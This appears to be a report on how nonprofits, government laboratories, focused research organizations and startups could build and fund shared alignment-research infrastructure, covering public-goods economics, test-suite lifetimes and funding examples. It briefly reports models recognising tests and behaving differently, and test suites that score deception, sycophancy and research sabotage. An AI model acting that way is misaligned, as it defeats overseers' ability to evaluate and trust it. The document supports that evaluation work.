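# Nonprofits, Government Laboratories, Focused Research Organizations and Startups as Builders of Shared Infrastructure for Alignment Research

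## What shared infrastructure alignment research needs, and who could build it

Alignment researchers work on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on finding out whether they do. They work in AI companies, universities, government bodies and small independent groups, and most of them rely on shared infrastructure, meaning datasets, software, test suites and hosted services that many research groups use but did not build. Four kinds of organization could plausibly supply it: a nonprofit institute, a government laboratory, a focused research organization (a nonprofit team with one technical goal and a planned end date) and a startup.

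The word "alignment" has no settled meaning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors, notes that a common definition covers an AI system's goals and values as well as its behavior. Scientists still know little about what goals or values, if any, today's systems have, so most current work deals with behavior alone. The infrastructure therefore has to let researchers observe how a model behaves, preferably in conditions close to real use, and help them find out why.

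Testing models for alignment is hard because some of the most capable models can now recognize a test and behave differently in it. Casper and colleagues cite tests of Claude 4.6, a model from the AI developer Anthropic, by the evaluation group Apollo Research. The model's outputs expressed suspicion of being in a test so often that Apollo could not treat its results as reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Each group that builds its own tests from scratch has to discover and fix such problems by itself.

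### The main products

An evaluation framework is software for testing AI models. The researcher writes the test, and the framework sends the prompts, collects and scores the answers, and keeps the records. The UK's AI Security Institute built one called Inspect. Without a common framework, each team has to write its own code for these steps, and two teams can get different scores for the same model because their code differs.

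A test suite is a set of tests. Anthropic released one called Petri in October 2025. As Anthropic describes it, an "auditor" model simulates a situation, the model under test responds, and a "judge" model scores the transcript for bad behavior such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or help with harmful requests. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and new measures to make the tests more realistic. The AI Security Institute has used Petri to examine whether models tend to sabotage AI research.

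Labeled datasets are collections of examples with a judgment attached to each. The examples can come from a contest. Casper and colleagues cite one in which participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems in commercial use. If somebody labels each attack by method and result, other researchers can use the dataset to train an attack detector or test an existing one.

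Another kind of shared infrastructure is an open model released with its training records. Many companies let anyone download a finished model, but the download doesn't show how the model was trained. For Olmo 3, the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) also released the training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training), according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a newsletter post from the project's side. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry, an outside check, also lists the base model's training data as released and documented for the December 2025 version. With these records, a researcher who finds a bad habit in the model can look for the point in training where it appeared and the data that may have caused it.

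Hosted access to model internals serves people who cannot run a large model themselves. A research service such as the US National Deep Inference Fabric lets users inspect and alter the intermediate computations that commercial chat services hide. The essay *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* describes independent researchers as largely limited to models about the size of GPT-2, released in 2019, while AI companies hold most of the infrastructure. Open models and hosted services have since given these researchers access to larger models, though mostly ones below the frontier.

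### Why few groups will pay

Much of this infrastructure is close to what economists call a public good, which one person can use without using it up and from which others cannot easily be excluded. Clean air is the textbook example. A published evaluation framework is similar, since one more download costs almost nothing and takes nothing away from other users.

Research groups may fail to fund a shared tool even when it is worth more to them than it costs. In a hypothetical example, a tool costs $400,000 to build and 50 groups would each gain $20,000 from having it. Together they would gain $1,000,000, which is $600,000 more than the tool costs, but no group would spend $400,000 alone to gain $20,000. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $8,000 and come out $12,000 ahead. But a group that didn't pay would come out $20,000 ahead if the others still funded the tool, so each group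 has a reason to leave the cost to the others. If enough groups do so, nobody builds the tool.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put the point in general form for benchmarks, the standardized tests that researchers use to compare models. Let *B* be a benchmark's validity, roughly how much its scores reveal about a model's real quality. Let *V(B)* be the value of that validity to everyone, and *C(I)* the cost of investing an amount *I* in it. A planner acting for society would choose the investment that maximizes

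*V(B) − C(I)*.

A private producer captures only a fraction α of the value, and so maximizes

*αV(B) − C(I)*.

When α is below 1, the producer gains less than society does from each extra dollar invested, so it stops investing too early. In the illustration above, a single group has an α of 0.02, while a lone backer would need an α of at least 0.4 to break even.

This argument is theoretical and doesn't establish how large the shortfall is for any real benchmark. Esposito and Zhang do have data on costs, from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation work. Professionals doing the hardest, most specialized tasks earned 35 to 50 percent more per hour than in their main jobs, while those on routine tasks earned almost no premium. Questions hard enough to separate the best models require the more expensive specialists, who are needed again each time models improve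 so much that the old questions no longer tell them apart.

Even when shared tools are undersupplied, a user who gains more from a tool than it costs to build may build it and let everyone else use it for free. A large AI developer can be such a user. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is reason enough to have built it. Developers can also share some products with little loss of competitive advantage. Casper and colleagues give the example of filters that remove child sexual abuse material and bioweapon protocols from training data, since no developer gains from keeping such filters to itself. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete on aircraft but cooperate on safety.

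The problem is worse for work with no immediate user. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an analysis of insurance for frontier AI, concludes that exploratory safety research is probably undersupplied because its costs are fixed and upfront, while its results also benefit others. The paper presents this as a strong suspicion, without an estimate. The same argument is the standard justification for public research grants in any science.

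### Products that are only partly public

Hosted computing fails the first half of the definition because it is rival. A processor running one team's experiment is not free for another's. Sharing one loaded model among many users lets the same hardware serve more people, but only up to a limit. So the operator of a hosted service, unlike the publisher of a dataset, has a bill that grows with use and has to ration access by price, queue or some judgment of merit.

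Economists would call a secret test set a club good rather than a public good, because many people can benefit from it without using it up, but its owner can shut others out. The owner has good reason to do so. Once test questions are public, they tend to end up in training data, or developers tune their models to them, and a high score may then reflect memory more than ability. Esposito and Zhang therefore want live questions kept secret and the procedures around them made public. A founder who can exclude users can also charge them. In the illustration, any price between $8,000 and $20,000 would recover the cost if all 50 groups bought. But real groups differ in what they can afford, so a price that covers the cost will turn away some that would cost almost nothing to serve.

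Publishing everything, even where possible, is not enough, because free code that nobody maintains soon stops working with new models. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) warns against equating open source with public good, arguing that open AI needs institutions and commitments to sustain and distribute it.

Shared infrastructure can also be dual use, meaning that it helps both safety research and the building of more capable AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for answers people prefer and improves both safety and performance. Software for safety research can also improve performance with little repurposing, and a shared pool of computing can train harmful systems as readily as it can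 test them. Bucknall and colleagues add, however, that so much infrastructure for AI development already exists that one more safety tool may add very little to it.

The $600,000 surplus in the illustration includes only the gains to the 50 groups, not any harm from dual use. If free release also sped up dangerous work elsewhere, and the harm exceeded $600,000, open supply would be a mistake. Nobody can reliably estimate that harm. It is presumably close to zero for an ordinary logging tool, but it is a much more serious worry for a capable open model, because anyone can modify the model and its developer can't recall it. Although the public-good argument favors giving products away, dual use is sometimes a reason to restrict access, for example through a hosted service whose operator can refuse users.

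### AI safety as a global public good

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest application of the argument to AI safety as a whole. It is an Oxford-led analysis with co-authors from institutions in China, the United States, Europe and elsewhere. Its core claim is that a company bears the full cost of its safety measures but cannot capture the benefits, which spread across borders, so companies and countries alike have reason to wait for someone else to act. The paper also distinguishes safety knowledge, which often behaves like a public good, from the computing power, research money and specialists needed to produce it, which are rival and excludable, so a funder has to compete for them.

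Blomquist and colleagues also distinguish public goods by how they are produced. Some need contributions from everybody, as the phasing-out of ozone-destroying chemicals did. Others are limited by the weakest contributor, as disease control is by the country with the weakest surveillance. Others need a single "best shot", a breakthrough that everyone can then use. An evaluation framework looks most like a best shot, since one good framework serves the field better than ten mediocre ones. This favors concentrating money on a few builders.

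The analysis includes several reservations about its own framing. Calling safety everyone's responsibility may weaken the pressure on the few companies and states that build frontier AI. Safety requirements may slow poorer countries' access to a technology whose rules they had little part in writing. Companies may invest less if they have to share advances they paid to develop. Safety work is also often hard to separate from work on capabilities, which the analysis calls the "safety-capability paradox".

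The reservations about accountability and private investment matter most to funders of infrastructure. A tool built with donated or public money may partly replace what an AI developer would otherwise have spent, in which case the field gains less than the tool is worth. The analysis relies largely on comparisons with climate, nuclear safety and global health, and does not recommend policies. It gives good reasons to pool money but does not settle what kind of organization should spend it.

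### Four forms of organization

The candidates differ first of all in ownership and money.

| Form | Who owns it | Who pays | Who keeps any surplus | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit institute | No one; a board controls it | Mainly donors and grant-makers | The institute, for its mission | Open-ended, while grants continue |
| Government laboratory | The state, or a body with the state as main sponsor | Mainly taxpayers | The laboratory or the treasury, under public budget rules | Open-ended, while political support continues |
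| Focused research organization | No one of its own; a board or parent nonprofit controls it | Donors or public grants, for one project | The project, or a nonprofit successor | Until a planned end date |
| Startup | Founders, staff and investors | Investors first, customers later | The owners | Until it fails or someone buys it; open-ended if it makes money |

Ai2 is a nonprofit institute. Argonne National Laboratory, which belongs to the US Department of Energy, is a government laboratory that already supplies something close to alignment infrastructure. *ALCF launches first large-scale AI inference service for open science* (Collins, 2026) reports that researchers across the country can now use AI models running on Argonne's supercomputers. A focused research organization, or FRO, is also a nonprofit, so its legal papers may look much like Ai2's. Its distinguishing features are a full-time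 team, a single goal and an end date, after which someone else must take over whatever it builds. A startup may register as a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter names a public purpose alongside profit, but it still has investors who expect a return.

Real projects often combine several kinds of institution. Researchers at Northeastern University run the National Deep Inference Fabric on publicly funded computers. Petri began in a fellowship program at Anthropic, which handed its development to Meridian Labs in May 2026. Meridian is a nonprofit that also maintains Inspect, which began in government. Anthropic said it made the change because people across the industry would find the results more credible if the tool were independent of any AI company. *Open by design* (2026) reports that Ai2 won $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia to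 build open AI infrastructure for science. The new machines use Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia is both a donor and a supplier.

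## Specifying the product and how it will be judged

A funder can choose among the four forms more easily once it knows what it wants to buy. Six questions cover most of what it needs to know. Is the product a one-time build or a continuing service? How many people and how much computing does it need? Does it need access to models that AI developers have not released? Must part of it stay secret? Would any users pay for it? And how much would it help people who are trying to build more capable AI?

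One hypothetical product is a dataset of 20,000 attacks on AI systems, each labeled with its method and result. Another is a hosted service that lets outside researchers inspect the internals of a large open model.

| Question | Labeled dataset | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| One-time or continuing? | Mostly a one-time build, with occasional additions | Continuing, and useless on the day it stops |
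| People and computing? | Many part-time labelers, a few engineers, little computing | Engineers on call and many processors |
| Unreleased models? | Helpful for covering the newest systems, but not essential | Unnecessary for open models, essential for studying the frontier |
| Secrecy? | A portion held back for testing detectors, and any attack that still works | Users' unpublished experiments, and the model itself if it is unreleased |
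| Would anyone pay? | AI developers might, mostly for exclusive use | Companies probably would, academics only out of grants |
| Help to capabilities work? | Little, though it could help attackers | Some, since the same access helps people improve models |

The answer to the first question has the largest effect on the budget. If two people each spend ten minutes labeling every attack and earn $60 an hour, the labels take about 6,700 hours and cost $400,000, after which the funder can stop paying. A hosted service that costs $100,000 a month in processors and salaries reaches $400,000 after four months and $3.6 million after three years. Anyone who funds the service has to decide at the start how long to promise to keep it running.

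The size of a product also matters, because ordinary research grants fit some products badly. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Mid-Scale Science*, a guide for donors, describes a gap between grants to single professors and "big science" such as the Large Hadron Collider. Governments often fill it with centers of 20 or more professors from several universities, where each professor gets money for about one postdoctoral researcher or graduate student. Such centers suit open-ended discovery but are a poor way to build one large dataset or instrument, which needs a single tightly organized team. University pay also makes it hard to keep professional engineers. Renaissance Philanthropy has an interest in this diagnosis because it helps donors fund mid-scale projects. It has budgets of tens of millions of dollars in mind, far more than the $400,000 dataset, which one university group could probably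 manage with a labeling contractor. The hosted service is a worse fit for a university.

A product that needs unreleased models depends on the developer's permission. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, got unusually deep access to Anthropic in October 2026 to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's research. In return, Anthropic could redact anything not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that material had been redacted. That may be good enough for an audit, but a shared dataset with most of its contents removed would be nearly useless. Before hiring anyone, a founder who needs such access should therefore find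 out what the developer will let users see.

Some requirements for shared infrastructure conflict. An AI developer that pays for a dataset will often want exclusive access, which defeats the purpose of sharing it. A dataset of attacks is most useful while the attacks still work, but that is also when publishing it is most dangerous.

### How long a test suite lasts

In the table, a dataset counts as something a team can finish. This is doubtful for test suites, because AI is advancing fast and models may soon pass all the tests.

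METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months.

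Let *h* be the best model's horizon today, *H* the length of the hardest tasks in a new suite, and *d* the doubling time. The best models will solve half of those tasks after

*L = d × log₂(H / h)*.

If the hardest tasks are four times as long as the present horizon, the horizon reaches them after two doublings, so *L* is 7.2 months. *L* is measured from when the team chooses the tasks, so a team that takes six months to build the suite gets about five weeks of use from it. To get a year of use after six months of building, the team needs tasks 32 times as long as the horizon at the start. With a starting horizon of 24 hours, those tasks would take about 770 hours, or 19 working weeks.

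METR measures how long a task takes by having people attempt it, which is expensive for tasks of that length. A METR staff member estimates in *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) that two attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost more than $1 million. At the same rate, the cost would be about $24 million if the tasks took 770 hours each. Nobody is likely to spend that, so test builders will have to estimate the times instead, as METR already does for many of its longest tasks.

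A suite also becomes less informative before models have solved all of it. By early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at more than 80 percent of METR's tasks. METR put its time horizon at about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because so few unsolved tasks remained. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year but by early March thought this was much too low, so specialists can evidently misjudge how long a suite will stay useful too.

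The estimate that a suite planned at four times the horizon would last seven months rests on a trend that looks solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, which would put the suite's life between 6.5 and 7.9 months. The horizons themselves are much less certain. A systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, and the suite would then last anywhere from 3 to 11.5 months, unless its own task times had the same error. Equal multiples of length also may not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found in data on 228 tasks and 26 models that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Difficulty rose more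 steadily outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, so this matters less for a new suite of long tasks.

A bigger doubt is that the trend may not apply to the work being tested. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train on the result. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that, at 80 percent success, extrapolations of METR's horizons were 33 times as long as the horizons in OpenAI's data on its own work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. A suite of messy research tasks may therefore stay useful longer than one of self-contained programming problems, though it will be harder to score.

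Tests of ability become outdated as models complete longer tasks, but a test of conduct, such as whether a model deceives its user, stops being useful once models learn to recognize it. No doubling time predicts when that will happen. The team will need to keep writing new tests of both kinds, so a funder should budget for a test suite as a continuing service even if the first version looks like a one-time build.

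### What AI agents have made cheaper

While tests are losing their usefulness faster, some of the software around them has become much cheaper to write. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor, now do much of the work. In May 2026 Sumner, the creator of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, had up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude at a time translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Translating the 535,496 lines took 11 days and about $165,000 of AI use at list prices. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, the AI use cost 22 percent as much as their labor would have, not counting Sumner's own time. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a model that was unreleased at the time.

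GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot coding agent, producing more than 800,000 lines. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, puts the cost at about $120,000 in AI charges plus three weeks of one engineer's time, compared with an estimated year or two for a whole team. Toub (2026), the engineer, writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that nobody could have afforded a rewrite this large before agents. The work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 batches of changes, with automated tests and human review, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). GitHub sells Copilot, so it too had a reason to report success.

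Both projects translated a program that already worked. Engineer's Codex points out that the old program is then the specification, whereas someone writing a new program has to decide what it should do, often by trial and error. Bun also had a test suite that made more than a million checks and did not depend on the old language. The tests still missed 19 known faults, mostly where code looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, the old program ignored a stray byte at the end of a text, but the new one crashed.

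These cases suggest that, in alignment research, moving an old test suite to a new framework or rewriting a slow server should now take little effort. They don't show that agents can design a good test. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

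Sharing code still makes sense when code becomes cheaper to write. If agents cut the cost of the earlier $400,000 tool to 22 percent, or $88,000, still none of the 50 groups will build it alone for a gain of $20,000. If the cost falls to $15,000, every group has reason to build its own, and the field spends $750,000 on 50 versions that may all give different scores. Each group also takes on work that continues after the build. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) notes that even when code is free, someone has to choose it, adapt it, verify it and keep it working.

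The case for a large engineering team is nonetheless weaker than it was two years ago. A funder who receives a proposal for 15 engineers to write an evaluation framework should ask why five could not do it. But agents do little to reduce the other large costs. The project in the dataset example still has to pay labelers if the point is to record human judgment. An agent can write the software for a hosted service, but the service still needs processors to run the model. Agents also cannot get a developer to give access to an unreleased model, and the product needs upkeep for as long as people use it.

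### What to count as success

Focused research organizations, typically teams of 10 to 30 people, commit to measurable milestones in advance, and nonprofits, government laboratories and startups could do the same. The milestones have to allow for AI progress. A team that promises 500 tasks by December can deliver them and find that models already solve most of them. A better milestone would be that the best public model fails at least three quarters of the hardest tasks on the day of release.

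After release, the easiest measure to collect is the number of dependent projects, meaning other software that lists the product as a requirement. This measure works best for software libraries, since a dataset or hosted service may have heavy use but few dependents. It also misses most work inside AI companies, which rarely shows up in public code. If Anthropic had not reported its use of Petri, a count of public projects would have missed one of the tool's most important users.

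Outside contributors are a sign that people care enough about a product to improve it, but this measure is becoming less reliable. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), an economic model of open-source software, describes a shift in which people use packages through AI instead of reading the documentation, reporting bugs and talking to maintainers. Use can then rise while visible engagement falls. A long list of bug reports is also hard to interpret, since the product may be popular or it may be broken.

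Cost per active user is easier to manipulate, though it looks more businesslike. The hosted service in the example costs $1.2 million a year, or $30,000 per user if 40 researchers run demanding experiments on it. If the operator also lets in 1,160 students for a short class exercise, the figure drops to $1,000, although the service supports no more research than before. A secret test set that three governments rely on would score very badly on this measure because it has so few users.

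In a paper that Willison (2025) quotes, Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou of Harvard Business School estimate the supply-side value of widely used open-source software at $4.15 billion and its demand-side value at $8.8 trillion. The Decoder's *Open source and nearly 3000 developers are the digital foundation* explains that the smaller figure is what it would cost to rewrite all the software once, and the larger is what it would cost if every company that uses it had to write its own.

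Neither method would correctly value the $400,000 tool. Its supply-side value is $400,000 and its demand-side value is 50 times that, or $20 million, but the 50 groups gain only $1 million from it in total. The demand-side value is too high because none of the groups would have built the tool for itself. Both values also fall when agents make rewriting the tool cheaper, even if it is as useful as ever. A funder who sees a large demand-side figure in a grant application should ask how many users would have built their own tool.

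The Harvard figures cover only software that became widely used, so they have survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted. Sumner writes that the default outcome for projects as ambitious as Bun is the "graveyard of dead side projects". Suppose a funder backs ten tools at $400,000 each, and one produces $1 million in benefits while the others find no users. The successful tool returned two and a half times its cost, but the funder spent $4 million to produce $1 million in benefits. Any comparison of organizational forms that starts from well-known successes has the same bias, so it also needs to count each form's failures.

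The most meaningful measure is probably the number of papers that researchers could not have written without the product, but it is also the hardest to establish. Authors may thank a service out of courtesy when they could have done the work on a smaller model, and a tool may have arrived only slightly before an equivalent one. Anthropic had its own reasons to build Petri, so a donor who had paid for it could have claimed credit only for improving it or getting it released sooner. If a test suite stays useful for seven months, releasing it three months before an equivalent one is worth a good deal, but less than the suite's whole value.

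The operator of a hosted service can estimate how much the service adds if it has more good applicants than capacity. It can draw lots among applicants it rates about equally and follow both groups for a year or two. If those who lose the draw publish much the same work by other means, the service is adding less than its list of papers suggests. Anyone can download a free dataset, so its builders can't make this comparison. They can do little more than ask users what they would have done without it and treat the answers with some suspicion.

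## Placing the work in a nonprofit institute

A donor who helps fund a free dataset or test suite usually can't tell how much the donation added to it. The best-known economic argument for nonprofits starts from this uncertainty.

### What the ban on distributing profits does

A nonprofit institute may earn a surplus and pay its staff and directors reasonable salaries, but it may not distribute any surplus to the people who control it. *Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law* (Hansmann, 1981) calls this rule the "nondistribution constraint". The institute must keep the surplus and use it for its purpose. It also can't issue ordinary shares, because a share gives its owner a claim on profits along with a vote. A board controls the institute and may answer to members or choose its own successors.

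Hansmann treats a donation as a kind of purchase. Suppose a company offers to send 100 pounds of dried milk to hungry children in Africa for ten dollars. The buyer can't easily find out whether the milk arrived, so the company's owners could send less and keep the difference. A nonprofit's managers have less reason to cheat because they can't keep the difference. Hansmann calls the general problem "contract failure", meaning that an ordinary contract doesn't let buyers make sure they get what they paid for.

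The same reasoning applies to public goods, and Hansmann's examples include scientific research. If 50 groups each pay $8,000 toward the $400,000 tool in the earlier illustration, none can tell what its own $8,000 added. A company could build a $300,000 version and keep the other $100,000. A nonprofit that built the cheaper version would still have to spend the remaining $100,000 on its mission.

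How much this matters for alignment research depends on what outsiders can inspect. Anyone can read and run the code of an open evaluation framework, so users soon notice a bad one. Hansmann's argument is much stronger for a secret test set, because users can't see the questions and have to trust the owner to have written good ones and kept them from AI developers who would pay to see them. With hosted access to model internals, users notice an outage at once but can't easily tell whether the operator reads their unpublished experiments. Unlike the ten-dollar donor, a foundation that gives millions can hire experts to inspect the work and can pay in stages, which makes a contract with a company more practical.

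*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), a law journal article, rejects the argument altogether. Managers who can't take profits can still seek higher pay or an easier life, and a poor product takes less effort to make in either kind of organization. Untrustworthy people can also set up nonprofits, so buyers can infer little about quality from the nonprofit form.

This reply is also theoretical, and it assumes that managers mainly want income and leisure. Staff at a research institute are more likely to be tempted by an interesting new question. If they take money to maintain a tool and then spend their time on a paper, they may have broken a promise to the donor, but they haven't distributed any profit. The nonprofit form prevents only one kind of diversion, so a funder should check the work as closely as it would check a company's.

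The nonprofit form also has disadvantages. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) mentions the inefficiency of having no shareholders to control managers. If a nonprofit's project runs a year late, no owner loses money, so the donor has to notice. A nonprofit also can't sell shares to investors. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025), a prominent venture capitalist promised to raise $100 million for EleutherAI, a small nonprofit AI laboratory, if it gave up its charitable status. That was more than 30 times the laboratory's annual budget, but its director, Stella Biderman, declined. Nonprofit status reassures donors only if they expect the organization to keep it, and foundations still ask Biderman, "How do we know you won't pull an OpenAI?" OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later restructured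 to raise capital.

### How grants shape the product

A nonprofit institute has no investors, so it builds what it can get grants for. If it has an unrestricted annual budget, a manager can assign an engineer to old code for three months without asking anyone. When money comes project by project, each proposal needs a beginning, an end and preferably something new to announce, so a new model fits better than a third year of repairs to an old one.

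Short grants also leave little time to find out whether a product is any good. Suppose a team with a one-year grant needs four months to write its next application and get an answer, so it has to start writing after eight months. If it released its product after six months, it can show the funder only two months of use, and hardly anyone will have published research with the product by then. So the team has a reason to choose a product that looks impressive at release.

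Ai2, the nonprofit behind the Olmo models, used to receive its money as an overall annual budget, but its funding now depends on proposals, GeekWire reports. Its main backer is now the $3.1 billion Fund for Science and Technology, a foundation that Ai2's late founder, Paul Allen, left instructions to create. People with knowledge of the situation told GeekWire that the changing funding environment contributed to senior staff leaving, although the foundation said Ai2's work and mission remained the same.

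Other donors have given Ai2 money for particular projects. In November 2026 Google provided about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a Google weather model into an open tool for climate projections (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). This broadens Ai2's support but doesn't pay for anything that alignment researchers need. The $152 million award from the National Science Foundation and Nvidia is more relevant to them because it pays for open models. GeekWire's *Allen Institute for AI lands $152M from Nvidia and NSF* describes a five-year project, or about $30 million a year in funding and infrastructure. Five years is enough time to build and maintain several generations of models, but far too long for a fixed list of test tasks, which may stay useful for only seven months.

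### What nonprofits have built

EleutherAI started in July 2020 as a server on the chat platform Discord, for people who wanted to make an open equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-3. It became a nonprofit institute in early 2023, when 20 scientists could work for it full-time, according to The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*. It now lists 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. In early 2025 its budget was under $3 million a year, and its backers included Open Philanthropy, the Omidyar Network and two AI companies, Hugging Face and Stability AI.

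Its most widely used tool is probably the Language Model Evaluation Harness. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) draws on the developers' three years of experience with the harness. It reports that results are sensitive to how a researcher sets up a test, and that knowledge of good practice was scattered among separate groups. The harness puts some of that knowledge into code that anyone can run.

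The tool was still under active development in May 2026. The release notes by Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2026), in *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*, list five new sets of tests, 25 first-time contributors and many repairs. Before the repairs, the harness dropped the body of the question in one reading test and corrupted answers that contained brackets in a science test. Errors like these can give every user a wrong score, and one repair fixes the problem for everyone who installs the update. Some of the help comes from companies with products to support. For instance, a contributor from IBM repaired the connection to IBM's Watsonx models.

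EleutherAI's Pythia models, released in 2023, are now mostly of historical interest. They came in many sizes but had a consistent architecture and were trained on data in the same order, so researchers could study how size and training affected behavior while holding much else constant. *Pythia* (2023) used them to study gender bias and memorization, among other subjects. Stability AI provided the computing power for training, and the cloud company CoreWeave provided some for evaluation. EleutherAI's models have had more than 100 million downloads, but this is a poor measure of how many people use them, since one automated job can download a model many times.

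On November 30, 2026, Ai2, another nonprofit, released Olmicro, which it presented as filling the gap left by the aging Pythia suite. Olmicro has five models, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), and includes the code, logs and copies of the models saved throughout training. This replacement came about three and a half years after Pythia's release, so many researchers must have spent some time working with outdated models.

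Ai2 is much larger than EleutherAI. According to GeekWire, it had about 200 staff in March 2026 and had released more than 300 models and other products, which had been downloaded more than 33 million times. Its Olmo 3 models of November 2025 have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. To make an improved version of the larger model, Ai2 extended one stage of training by 21 days on 224 processors, or about 113,000 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per processor-hour, that would cost about $226,000. Ai2 can afford this, but it would have taken more than 7 percent of EleutherAI's annual budget.

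Ai2 then lost much of the team. Ali Farhadi, its chief executive, left in March 2026, and by May at least ten former staff had gone to Microsoft, including the core of the Olmo project. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit" and questioned whether donations were best spent on keeping up with technology giants. Ai2 has still continued to release infrastructure, including Olmicro and, in October, new open software for training large models. Most of its other announcements from August to November were about climate, satellite images, robots and AI assistance for scientists. Alignment researchers benefit from Ai2's work but are only one of its audiences.

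METR supplies the task suites used to measure the time horizons discussed in the previous section, which forecasters of AI progress now commonly use as a reference point. A commercial customer seems unlikely to pay more than $1 million for specialists to attempt a new set of long tasks and then let METR publish the results, but a nonprofit can do this work for as long as donors are willing to fund it.

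Nonprofits have also supplied research software and computing. Transluce, which launched in 2024, makes Docent, a tool for searching and summarizing long transcripts of AI agents. The Center for AI Safety has let outside safety researchers use a computing cluster for free. A nonprofit can allocate limited computing time by research merit, whereas a company would normally sell it.

These are among the best-known nonprofits in AI, so a funder can't infer from their record how often new institutes fail. The larger products also relied on unusual gifts, such as Paul Allen's fortune or donated processors, and a new institute may not find an equivalent.

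### Resolution's plan for a large institute

*Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported in June 2026 that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and Timaeus, a small alignment-theory group, had founded a nonprofit called Sequent. They renamed it Resolution two weeks after the launch because a startup that works on formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check software, was already called Sequent (Irving, *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*).

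Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. It set out to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, and at least ten times as much later if it could show success with many parallel lines of research. Its founders want good reasons to believe that a superintelligent system would be aligned before anyone trains it. One line of work is a better theory of how neural networks learn. Another is an attempt to prove that a training method would make unsafe behavior tolerably rare, given enough training and data. The proofs would rest on assumptions that real networks may not meet, so Resolution would also run experiments. The founders are pursuing several approaches because they don't know of any single one that is highly likely to succeed.

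Resolution plans for AI agents to do much of the mathematics and run many of the experiments, so it will have to build software for checking their work, for instance by having a model from a different developer review it. Other groups might find this software very useful, but it is a by-product of the research. Resolution would therefore be a poor choice for a funder whose main aim is a dataset or a hosted service.

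The planned structure is a compromise between one large institute and several small ones. A handful of research directors would have substantial freedom over the direction, culture and hiring of their own divisions, and would report to Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the AI Security Institute. With five directors, each division would have at most 8 to 16 people, about as many as all of EleutherAI. The founders also want people from different fields to talk regularly, because they think superintelligence could arrive within three years, and separate groups that exchange ideas every six months would do so only six times in that period.

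The divisions would share the cost of security. AI developers now keep some of their most capable models from general release for significant periods, and may refuse to lend them to outside groups that can't protect them. If adequate protection costs $2 million a year, five separate institutes would spend $10 million, while five divisions of one institute could share it for $2 million. This seems to be the best argument for a large institute, and it applies to any infrastructure that needs unreleased models.

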